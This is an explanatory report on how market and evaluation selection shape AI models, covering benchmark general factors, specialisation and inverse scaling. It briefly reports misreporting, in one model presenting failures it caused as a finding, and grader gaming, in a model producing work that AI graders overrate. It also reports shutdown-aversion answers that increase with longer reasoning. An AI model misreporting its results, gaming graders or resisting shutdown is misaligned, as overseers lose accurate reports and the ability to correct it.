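A cheaper model can be the better choice even when its answers are worse. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly at $1 per question, and another answers 90% correctly at $0.10. The stronger model costs $0.90 more per question and is 5 percentage points more likely to be right. If wrong answers have no value but do no harm, it is worth buying only when a correct answer is worth more than $18. A hospital might pay for the stronger model, while a company that sorts customer emails might choose the cheaper one.

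Leading models also lose their advantage as cheaper ones catch up. Reed (2026) mentions in *The Goodhart Singularity* that DeepSeek reached GPT-4's level with a fraction of the computing power. A buyer who needed only that level would have had little reason to pay for more.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what selection by price alone can do. They put 20 agents in a market where each had to work out sums such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their starting instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

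In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors and having the model rewrite that agent's instructions with some variation. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and had no information about the market's rules.

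Each market ran ten times for 25 rounds, as did a comparison in which the researchers removed two agents at random in each round.

| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The first agents were heading for bankruptcy in both markets. In the market that charged for tokens, they lost about 209 units per round on average, so they could last about five rounds. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. By the end, the instructions in the market with fines were to work step by step and check calculations, while those in the market with charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

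Accuracy collapsed even though nobody had selected for wrong answers. The model needed to write out its reasoning to get such sums right, and the instructions that reduced token use prevented it from doing so. Across all the agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. The rise under random removal was not statistically significant, but rewriting itself may make instructions more careful, so selection may not explain all the improvement in the market with fines.

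The underlying model was equally capable in every market. Selection changed only how much of that ability the agents used, and in the market that charged for tokens, it eliminated the agents that used more. The result depends on customers paying the same for right and wrong answers, which few would do knowingly. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields nobody can check the answers, or nobody does. Developers who judge agents by visible tests can be in a similar position. If every model passes, as in SpecBench, they have no reason to pick any but the cheapest, which may have a large hidden gap.

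Selection for safety can also keep the most capable model off the market. If a developer judges its best model too dangerous to release, customers can only choose among weaker ones. The unreleased model can still influence many later ones if the developer uses it internally for research or to produce training data.

### Does competition favour agents that value intelligence itself?

These examples concern present-day models, which people train, test and sell. A more ambitious argument concerns agents that improve themselves and compete over a long time. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent agent whose only aim is to make paperclips.

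*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that an intelligent agent devoted to making paperclips could exist but argues that it would lose to others. As an agent learns more, the concepts it uses to understand the world change. The paperclip maker would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new terms, and resist any change to itself that would make it more adaptable but weaken its goal. A rival whose goal is greater intelligence would avoid this effort and gradually take over. The essay does not claim that the winner would be kind to people.

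Even a small handicap could matter over a long enough time. In the replicator equation, if the paperclip makers' growth rate is 0.01 lower than a rival's, a rival that starts as 1% of the population grows to more than half of it after about 460 units of time.

The obvious reply is that a paperclip maker can value intelligence as a means, since a cleverer agent makes more paperclips. The essay grants this, but says that it leaves open which motives last under selection. However, thinking takes resources, and an agent that values intelligence for its own sake may spend too much on it. Suppose an agent that spends $x$ percent of its resources on thinking grows at a rate of

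$$0.2\sqrt{x} - 0.02x$$

An agent that values thinking only as a means, such as a paperclip maker, would spend 25% on thinking and grow at a rate of 0.5. An agent that values thinking for its own sake and spends 49% on it would grow at 0.42, so it would lose. It could avoid this by thinking less now so it can think more later, but then it would behave just like the paperclip maker. Its only advantage would be that it doesn't have to keep track of what a paperclip is, and nobody has measured how much effort that takes.

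According to the essay, its selection argument is wrong if, in complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.

A commenter answered with the example of ants, which are very successful because they suit their particular surroundings so well. The commenter suggested that software could go further, with huge numbers of simple agents perhaps beating a few very intelligent ones if the simple agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from competitors. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, humans could change the environment faster than ants could adapt.

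That reply is right about power but changes the measure of success. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and ants have done very well by that measure without controlling anything. Ants show that success doesn't require intelligence, but the commenter needs a stronger point. Because ants and people mostly coexist, the example doesn't show intelligent agents routinely losing. Pilgrim's token market is closer to a direct contest, and the agents that reasoned less did win there. But arithmetic is hardly a complex environment, and none of those agents was pursuing intelligence.

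*Orthogonality is Expensive* argues that a specialist can ignore everything irrelevant to its task and exploit recurring patterns. Selection may then favor one general system, several, or many specialists, depending on how much skill a system must give up to become more general.

Competition may also end early if one agent with a foolish goal gains so much power that no rival can challenge it. The essay calls this possibility the real crux, but argues that even a sole ruler has to deal with new problems, repair itself and control its descendants, all of which reward intelligence. However, a ruler without rivals needs only enough intelligence to stay in power, so these demands don't select for ever greater intelligence.

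### Can models become generally intelligent in isolation?

Reed argues that an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would not become better at almost everything. We would expect it to if intelligence helped in every environment. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Reed disputes the further assumption that such automation would quickly produce systems that surpass people in every field.

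Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that for most work they have nothing to practise on. The internet contains a great deal of finished code, so a model that learns to predict code learns to write it. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice, not examples of the work, so learning more from each example would not help. As Reed puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public store of examples shows how to raise money from investors.

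Reed argues that simulations would not fill the gap either, because an isolated AI can't check whether they are realistic. Much of the missing information concerns what customers, voters or opponents will do, and it doesn't exist until they respond to something real. If an AI improved itself against its own tests, its scores would therefore rise without it becoming more capable in the real world. Reed calls this a "Goodhart singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems.

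If Reed is right, an isolated agent devoted to its own intelligence could lose to a narrower one that spent the same time dealing with customers. That result would be close to what *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says would refute it. But the essay's claim covers only agents that compete in rich environments, and Reed agrees that general ability would come from those environments. Reed and the essay disagree most over whether intelligence is a single thing that an agent can build up and then apply anywhere. Reed doubts that it is, but his premise would be too strong if models kept improving at unrelated tasks they had not practised.

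One commenter objected that general ability may not grow smoothly with practice. Networks sometimes memorize their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learn the general rule, which researchers call grokking. Enough practice in a few fields might produce a similar jump, though nobody knows how much is needed. The commenter also suggested that industries where AI is easy to introduce could supply the missing data cheaply. Reed could accept this, since the data would still come from experience outside the laboratory, but it would shorten the delay he expects.

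Isolation is also less of a handicap where a program can check success exactly. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, by playing against itself. This worked because the rules determine who has won. Programs can make similar checks in mathematics and much of programming, but not in negotiation.

Reed also doubts that an isolated AI could develop a better way to learn on the job, because it would have no varied set of real problems to compare methods on. This seems too pessimistic. A laboratory could withhold everything it has about a game or programming language, then measure how quickly different models learn it from scratch. That would test something close to Chollet's definition of intelligence without involving customers. It would not show whether the fastest learner could also learn to negotiate or run a company, where feedback is slow and other people react.

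## Do generally stronger AI models do better at each kind of task?

AI models that do well on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, usually do well on others. People's test scores show the same pattern. A general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and often for more of the variation in AI models' scores. But the figure for AI models describes a whole population of them, old and new, whereas someone choosing a model for a job usually chooses among a few of the best.

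### How a general factor comes out of a table of scores

Suppose four models take three tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 | −1.3 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 | −1.8 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | 1.3 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | 1.8 |

To get the last column, first put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. Then work out how closely each pair of tests agrees. The correlation is 0.6 between maths and coding and 0.8 for the other two pairs, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Finally, look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model:

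$$g = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_3 z_3, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2 = 1$$

Here each $z$ is a rescaled score and each $w$ is a weight. The best weights are 0.56 for maths, 0.56 for coding and 0.61 for science, and the weighted sum accounts for 82% of the variation in the table. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates out the variation in each test's scores that isn't shared with the other tests.

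The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. In this table it is coding minus maths, and it accounts for another 13%. D has the highest general score, but C is better at coding, so a developer selecting for coding alone would keep C. Even when a general factor is very strong, the model that scores highest on it may not be the best at a particular task.

### One large dimension and a small one

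The research group Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, whichever of two randomly chosen models scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on a benchmark from another category about 75% of the time, and on one from the same category about 80% of the time.

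Because scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is using the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all the main benchmarks in it had positive weights of similar size. Models scored higher on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, which require many actions, such as operating a computer, and lower if they were good at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's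 Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a stronger general factor than Epoch AI did. Across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark's correlation with it was above 0.76. Epoch AI's factor accounted for only half of the variation, perhaps partly because its benchmarks included video and computer games. Ten tests of nearly the same skill would produce a large factor even if models' other abilities were largely unrelated.

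### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so improving that ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

Models' scores can show a perfect general factor even when skills are correlated only because of how developers divide their effort. Suppose a model's score on each test equals the effort its developer put into that skill, with no carry-over to other skills. Three developers have budgets of 30, 60 and 90 units of effort, and each divides its budget equally between maths, coding and vision. Their models score 10, 20 and 30 on every test, so one component accounts for all the variation. But a developer that spent 60 units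 on coding alone would produce a model that scored 60 in coding and 0 in maths and vision.

Selection on a single test would therefore improve everything in the deep world but produce a narrow specialist in the contingent world. We can't tell which would happen from correlations among models that developers built to be good at many things.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. This spending would also fit Reed's view that models become good at what they practise. But it is not conclusive evidence, since training on specialised data might improve other abilities too.

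Comparing models released years apart also makes their abilities look more uniform across tasks than they are. One benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the general factor comes from models improving over time. Among 19 models that had taken the same five tests of knowledge, maths, coding and science, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. When Krakauer subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date, the share fell to 77%, but every pair of tests was still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. Steady progress therefore explains only part of the general factor.

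Model size is another possible common cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed public leaderboard results and found that the dominant factor seemed to mainly reflect model size. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the scores better, and the dominant factor disappeared. A general ability could still exist, because greater size might raise scores by increasing it. But if the factor mostly reflects size, it is little help in predicting how two models of the same size will differ.

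Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to check whether scores follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar when they gave ten models picture puzzles from Raven's test, which Proto and colleagues used to group people. The models' puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Their combined scores on the study's three psychological tests, including the puzzles, had a correlation of 0.86 with the same averages. The low correlation for the puzzles may therefore reflect trouble reading images more than a separate kind of reasoning.

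### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor in AI models reached a peak in early 2024 and has since declined. The models' general scores kept rising. What fell was the share of the variation between models that the factor accounted for:

| Models released | Share on four tests | Share on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 80% | 77% |
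| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% | not available |

Krakauer attributes the change to specialisation. In the first period, developers were all enlarging the same basic kind of model, so models differed mainly in how far along they were. Later, some developers concentrated on long reasoning and others on code or tool use, and models began to differ in kind.

That may be right, but the samples are tiny. The figures for five tests come from seven models in each period, and the 64% comes from four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores so that the tests were unrelated, the first component for five tests and seven models still exceeded about 58% one time in twenty. Four models were too few for this check. The evidence for a second factor among the newest models did not pass the check in any group large enough to test.

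The share can also fall without any specialisation, simply because models become more alike in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which is the same on every test, and a specific part with a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). If the general part has a variance of $V$, any two tests have a correlation of $r = V/(V+1)$, and the first component of five tests accounts for

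$$\frac{1 + 4r}{5}$$

of the variation. With $V = 9$ this is 92%, and with $V = 2.5$ it is 77%, the same as Krakauer's two figures. The specific abilities are equally varied in both cases. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the better models less room to pull ahead, so this explanation deserves as much attention as specialisation.

Krakauer's other argument for specialisation is weaker because it relies on negative correlations that are mostly inevitable. After removing the general factor from the five tests, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But once we subtract a model's overall level, a model that is above that level on one test must be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests whose remaining variation is equal, the average remaining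 correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The remaining positive correlations are more informative, and they linked competition maths with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

### When the leading models are close

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. Among the leaders, the order often depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores on Epoch AI's index and its two specialised versions:

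| | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led overall partly because of its record maths score of 170. A company choosing a model for programming would have done better to ignore the overall score.

The overall ranking is also uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the same model 5 points below Fable 5.1 on a rival index that combines different tests. As with the choice of weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, which of two models counts as generally stronger can depend on which reasonable mixture of tests is used. Even on one index, a lead of 2 points is small. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Fable 5.1's score as 166.

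The pattern continued with the next version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 commercially valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

### From benchmarks to paid work

Epoch AI also tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

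Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a major finding about those models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still designed a chart too cluttered to read easily.

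A month later, their successors scored about the same on the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on this work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task. Both companies' new models had higher index scores than the ones they replaced, but if the two rounds are comparable, only Anthropic's improved at Epoch AI's work.

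Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suggests a reason. Astra 6.2 can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and it seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. Most benchmarks specify the task exactly, so they would hardly detect the first problem, and some might reward the second.

These results come from one small employer, though, and the October round had only 11 tasks, so a few unusual results could produce much of a 17-point gap. No model passed any task partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If researchers drop every task that models master, the models will look unready however much they improve.

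The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

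This is strong evidence that general progress carries over to paid work, because the index covers many kinds of project and the models' benchmark scores were rising over the same period. But part of the increase came from giving the agents a better setup. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

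All-or-nothing judging also partly explains the speed of the rise. Suppose a project has 20 separate requirements, a client rejects the work if any one of them fails, and an agent meets each with probability $p$. The agent succeeds with probability $p^{20}$, so raising $p$ from 83% to 96% raises the success rate from about 2.4% to about 44%. A modest improvement in general ability can therefore turn an agent that almost never finishes a job into one that often does.

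The same arithmetic explains how a model can do very well on a benchmark and be nearly useless for some jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks. But the model completed only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which launched with leading scores on nineteen benchmarks, completed 1.25%. The index has 240 projects, so the two models differ by only three projects, which could easily be luck, but both were far from professional standard.

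We also can't use how long a project takes people to predict whether an agent will fail at it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer. In minutes, agents could finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a live video game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

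### How far a general score predicts success at one job

How useful a general score is depends mainly on how far apart the models are. Suppose models' general scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a particular job also calls for some specific ability unrelated to the general score. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that the model with the higher general score is also better at the job is:

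| Lead in general score | Correlation with the job is 0.9 | Correlation with the job is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 61% | 56% |
| 10 points | 93% | 76% |
| 20 points | over 99% | 92% |

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.9 between its index and the benchmarks that go into it, though the lowest was 0.46. For a job unlike any benchmark, 0.7 may be too high. The table is also based on the assumption that general ability never lowers performance, but stronger models score lower on some tasks.

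A large lead is therefore good evidence that a model will do a job better, but a 2-point lead is hardly better than chance at predicting this. Buyers and developers who have narrowed the choice to the leading models will learn more by trying each one on the work itself.

A general score can also show which of two models is better at a job even when neither is good enough to do it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge with a similar limitation. It ranked models in nearly the right order but credited GPT-5.5 with almost three times its true success rate.

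At the other extreme, both models may be good enough. Fable 5.2 had just set a record on Epoch AI's index, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that it was not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. For those purposes, customers will choose based on price, speed and style instead.

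## When do larger or longer-reasoning AI models do worse?

Larger language models usually score higher than smaller ones, and reasoning models usually score higher when they reason longer. On some tasks the opposite happens, which researchers call inverse scaling. A developer who chose models by their scores on such a task would keep the smaller model, or the one that reasons less.

### A contest to find tasks where larger models fail

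The best-known early examples of larger models doing worse come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest with a top prize of $100,000. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that 11 of the 99 entries won third prizes. None won a higher prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in practice.

One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten solved examples in which the good bets all happen to win and the bad ones all happen to lose. It then presents a case where the outcome is misleading. For example, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, took the bet and won. Such a bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no. Small models answered more or less at random. Larger ones picked up the pattern in the examples,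 where the winners had always been right to bet, so they answered yes and scored well below chance.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, suggested that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task" that a model can mistake for the real one. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the distractor always leads to the wrong one. If a model can do the distractor task on a fraction $e$ of the questions, can also do the real task on a fraction $h$, and guesses when it can do neither, then

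$$\text{accuracy} = h + \frac{1-e}{2}$$

| Model | $e$ | $h$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Large | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |

The medium model gets the lowest score, even though it can do more than the small one and reversing its answers would make them right 80% of the time.

If this explanation is right, scores should recover once models are capable enough, and many did. Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts) and used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. With a single solved example in the prompt, performance on those four levelled off or turned upwards. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy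 fell across several OpenAI models and then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

Even after this recovery, PaLM's largest version did no better than its smallest on many of the tasks. Some failures also have a different cause. In Memo Trap, the model must finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", but larger models are more likely to write "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. In another task, models had to copy sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance rose with size at first and then fell, as larger models began to follow the instructions they were supposed to copy.

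Contestants developed their tasks on GPT-3. To guard against flukes, McKenzie and colleagues, who organised the contest, then checked the results on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because contestants could have produced inverse scaling by marking correct answers as wrong. These people agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

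### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped large models with most of the contest's tasks. But too much reasoning can make models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Longer reasoning did little harm on the contest's tasks or on standard arithmetic tests, so they built new tasks to find out where it would hurt performance.

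The simplest prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have, which is always two. When the distractions were probabilities, all the models were almost always right with little or no reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while that of OpenAI's o3 improved. The models' written reasoning considers the simple answer and then returns to the distractions.

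OpenAI's models instead erred by treating a question as hard because it looked familiar. One question begins like the birthday paradox, giving the probability that two people in a room have the same birthday, but then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models recognized the paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding more irrelevant material helped o3, apparently because it disguised the paradox.

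Two other tasks look more like real work. In one, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it answered without reasoning. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing models some real students and their grades largely fixed this. The other task was a set of logic puzzles with many linked clues. In their shortest answers, models tended to work through the clues in order, while in their longest they tested every possibility and kept doubting what they had already worked out.

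Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. These answers don't measure ability. The researchers also singled out this question from 15 safety tasks because its trends were the clearest, and most of the other tasks showed little change.

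The researchers measured the effect of length in two ways. In some tests they set the reasoning limit. In others they had each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second method produced some of the largest drops, such as DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% on the fruit questions with five distractions. But it is much less convincing, because a model may give a long answer when it is already having trouble with the question, in which case the length didn't cause the error. When the researchers set the limit, R1's collapse on the fruit questions disappeared, but Claude Opus 4's decline remained.

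A simple model shows how extra thinking could do harm. Suppose that each time a model rechecks its work, it corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. If its accuracy is $a$ before a check, then afterwards it is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)f$$

If each check corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$, accuracy settles at $f/(f+s)$ after many checks. With $f = 0.2$ and $s = 0.05$, that is 80%. Accuracy therefore rises with every check on hard questions, where it starts at 30%, and falls on easy ones, where it starts at 98%. The fruit questions are an extreme case of easy questions, since the first answer is nearly always right and checking has almost nothing to correct.

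This roughly fits the finding in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) that extra reasoning starts to do harm after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. But if $f$ and $s$ were constant, accuracy on hard problems would never start to fall, so models must spoil more answers, or correct fewer, as their reasoning gets very long. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that output becomes unstable and repetitive at that point.

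Much extra reasoning is wasteful but harmless. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that adds length without changing the result from reasoning that makes a right answer wrong. Stopping earlier saves money in both cases but improves accuracy only in the second. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to trigger failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can hurt good models, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

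### Picking the questions that large models got wrong

Instead of designing new tasks, a researcher can search ordinary benchmarks for questions on which small models did better. This can mislead, because such questions will turn up even if large models are better at everything. Suppose a large model gets 80% of questions right and a small one 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the small model will be right and the large one wrong on about 140. On 140 new questions of the same kinds, the large model would still get about 80% right and the small one about 70%.

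Hakim (2026) searched in this way in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, giving 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The large models had a higher average score on 715 problems, and the small models had a higher average score on 115. On those 115, small models scored 66.1% and large models scored 41.5%.

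That gap comes partly from how the problems were chosen. A problem made the list only if small models led on it, so their lead on all 115 problems is not the sign of a systematic effect that Hakim takes it to be. Averaging over many models removes some of the luck, though related models often share the same quirks. The study also checks whether models had memorized the problems, but this doesn't address the selection effect. A better safeguard would be to choose the problems using half of the models and measure the gap on the other half.

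Hakim then tested an explanation, that large models talk themselves into mistakes. Their answers to these problems were 59% longer than those of small models. Seven models tried the problems again with instructions to be brief, for example to use under 50 words in mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, the small models' fell by 3.1, and the small models' overall lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The ranking reversed on only two of the five benchmarks:

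| Benchmark | Problems found | Small models' lead, normal prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| Science and technology | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| Common sense | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| Easy science | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| Reading comprehension | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

The two reversals are therefore based on at most 24 problems. Two of the four "large" models in this test, with 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, were too small to count as large in the main comparison.

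More seriously, almost any change of prompt might have narrowed the gap. The large models had done unusually badly on these problems with the normal prompt, so a prompt that only changed their answers at random would tend to raise their scores. A third prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity would have shown how much of the improvement came from shorter answers. Long answers quite plausibly cause some errors, but these results do not show how many.

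### Models that answer questions about images

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, made a much larger search among vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions, sorted by topic, and compared every pair of models within a family. They counted a comparison as a case of inverse scaling if it covered at least 20 questions and

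$$\text{questions only the smaller model got right} - \text{questions only the larger got right} \ge 5$$

They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of all the comparisons.

Luck can easily produce a difference of 5. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, the smaller one will come out ahead by at least 5 about 13% of the time. Only 133 of the cases were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and luck alone could produce up to about 520 in that many comparisons if size never mattered. Saxena and colleagues call these tests exploratory.

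In one of the strongest cases, a jigsaw task, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 32 billion scored 62%. The smaller model alone was right on 44 questions and the larger alone on 11, a split that luck would produce about once in 230,000 comparisons. Similar failures appeared in models from different companies. Thirteen topics produced cases in at least three of the four model families, and a task that involves viewing a scene from several angles produced them in all four.

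Saxena and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning modes. When they asked for step-by-step answers instead, the median advantage of the smaller model in the 375 cases fell from 8 questions to 0. This drop may overstate the benefit of step-by-step answers because, as in Hakim's retest, cases chosen for a large difference will tend to show a smaller one under any new prompt. In 251 cases the smaller model also became less accurate, which accounts for part of the change. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost.

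In 96 of the original 375 cases, about a quarter, the smaller model still led by at least 5. These cases are more convincing than the full set because the lead held under two different prompts, though with the same questions. Some of the supposed errors may still be faults in the benchmarks. Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 127 and judged about 16% of the questions to be badly labelled or ambiguous.

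The models within a family differ in training data and design as well as size, so the study cannot show that size itself caused the failures. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller model won just 9 of 666 comparisons.

### Do smarter systems behave less coherently?

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single consistent goal explains less of what they do. His evidence was a small survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the people who ranked coherence often disagreed with each other, and observers may judge an intelligent agent incoherent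 because they don't understand its plan.

Even if the conjecture is true, a more intelligent agent won't necessarily do worse. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If capability doubles while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5, effectiveness still rises by a quarter. When capability doubles, effectiveness falls only if the fraction drops by more than half.

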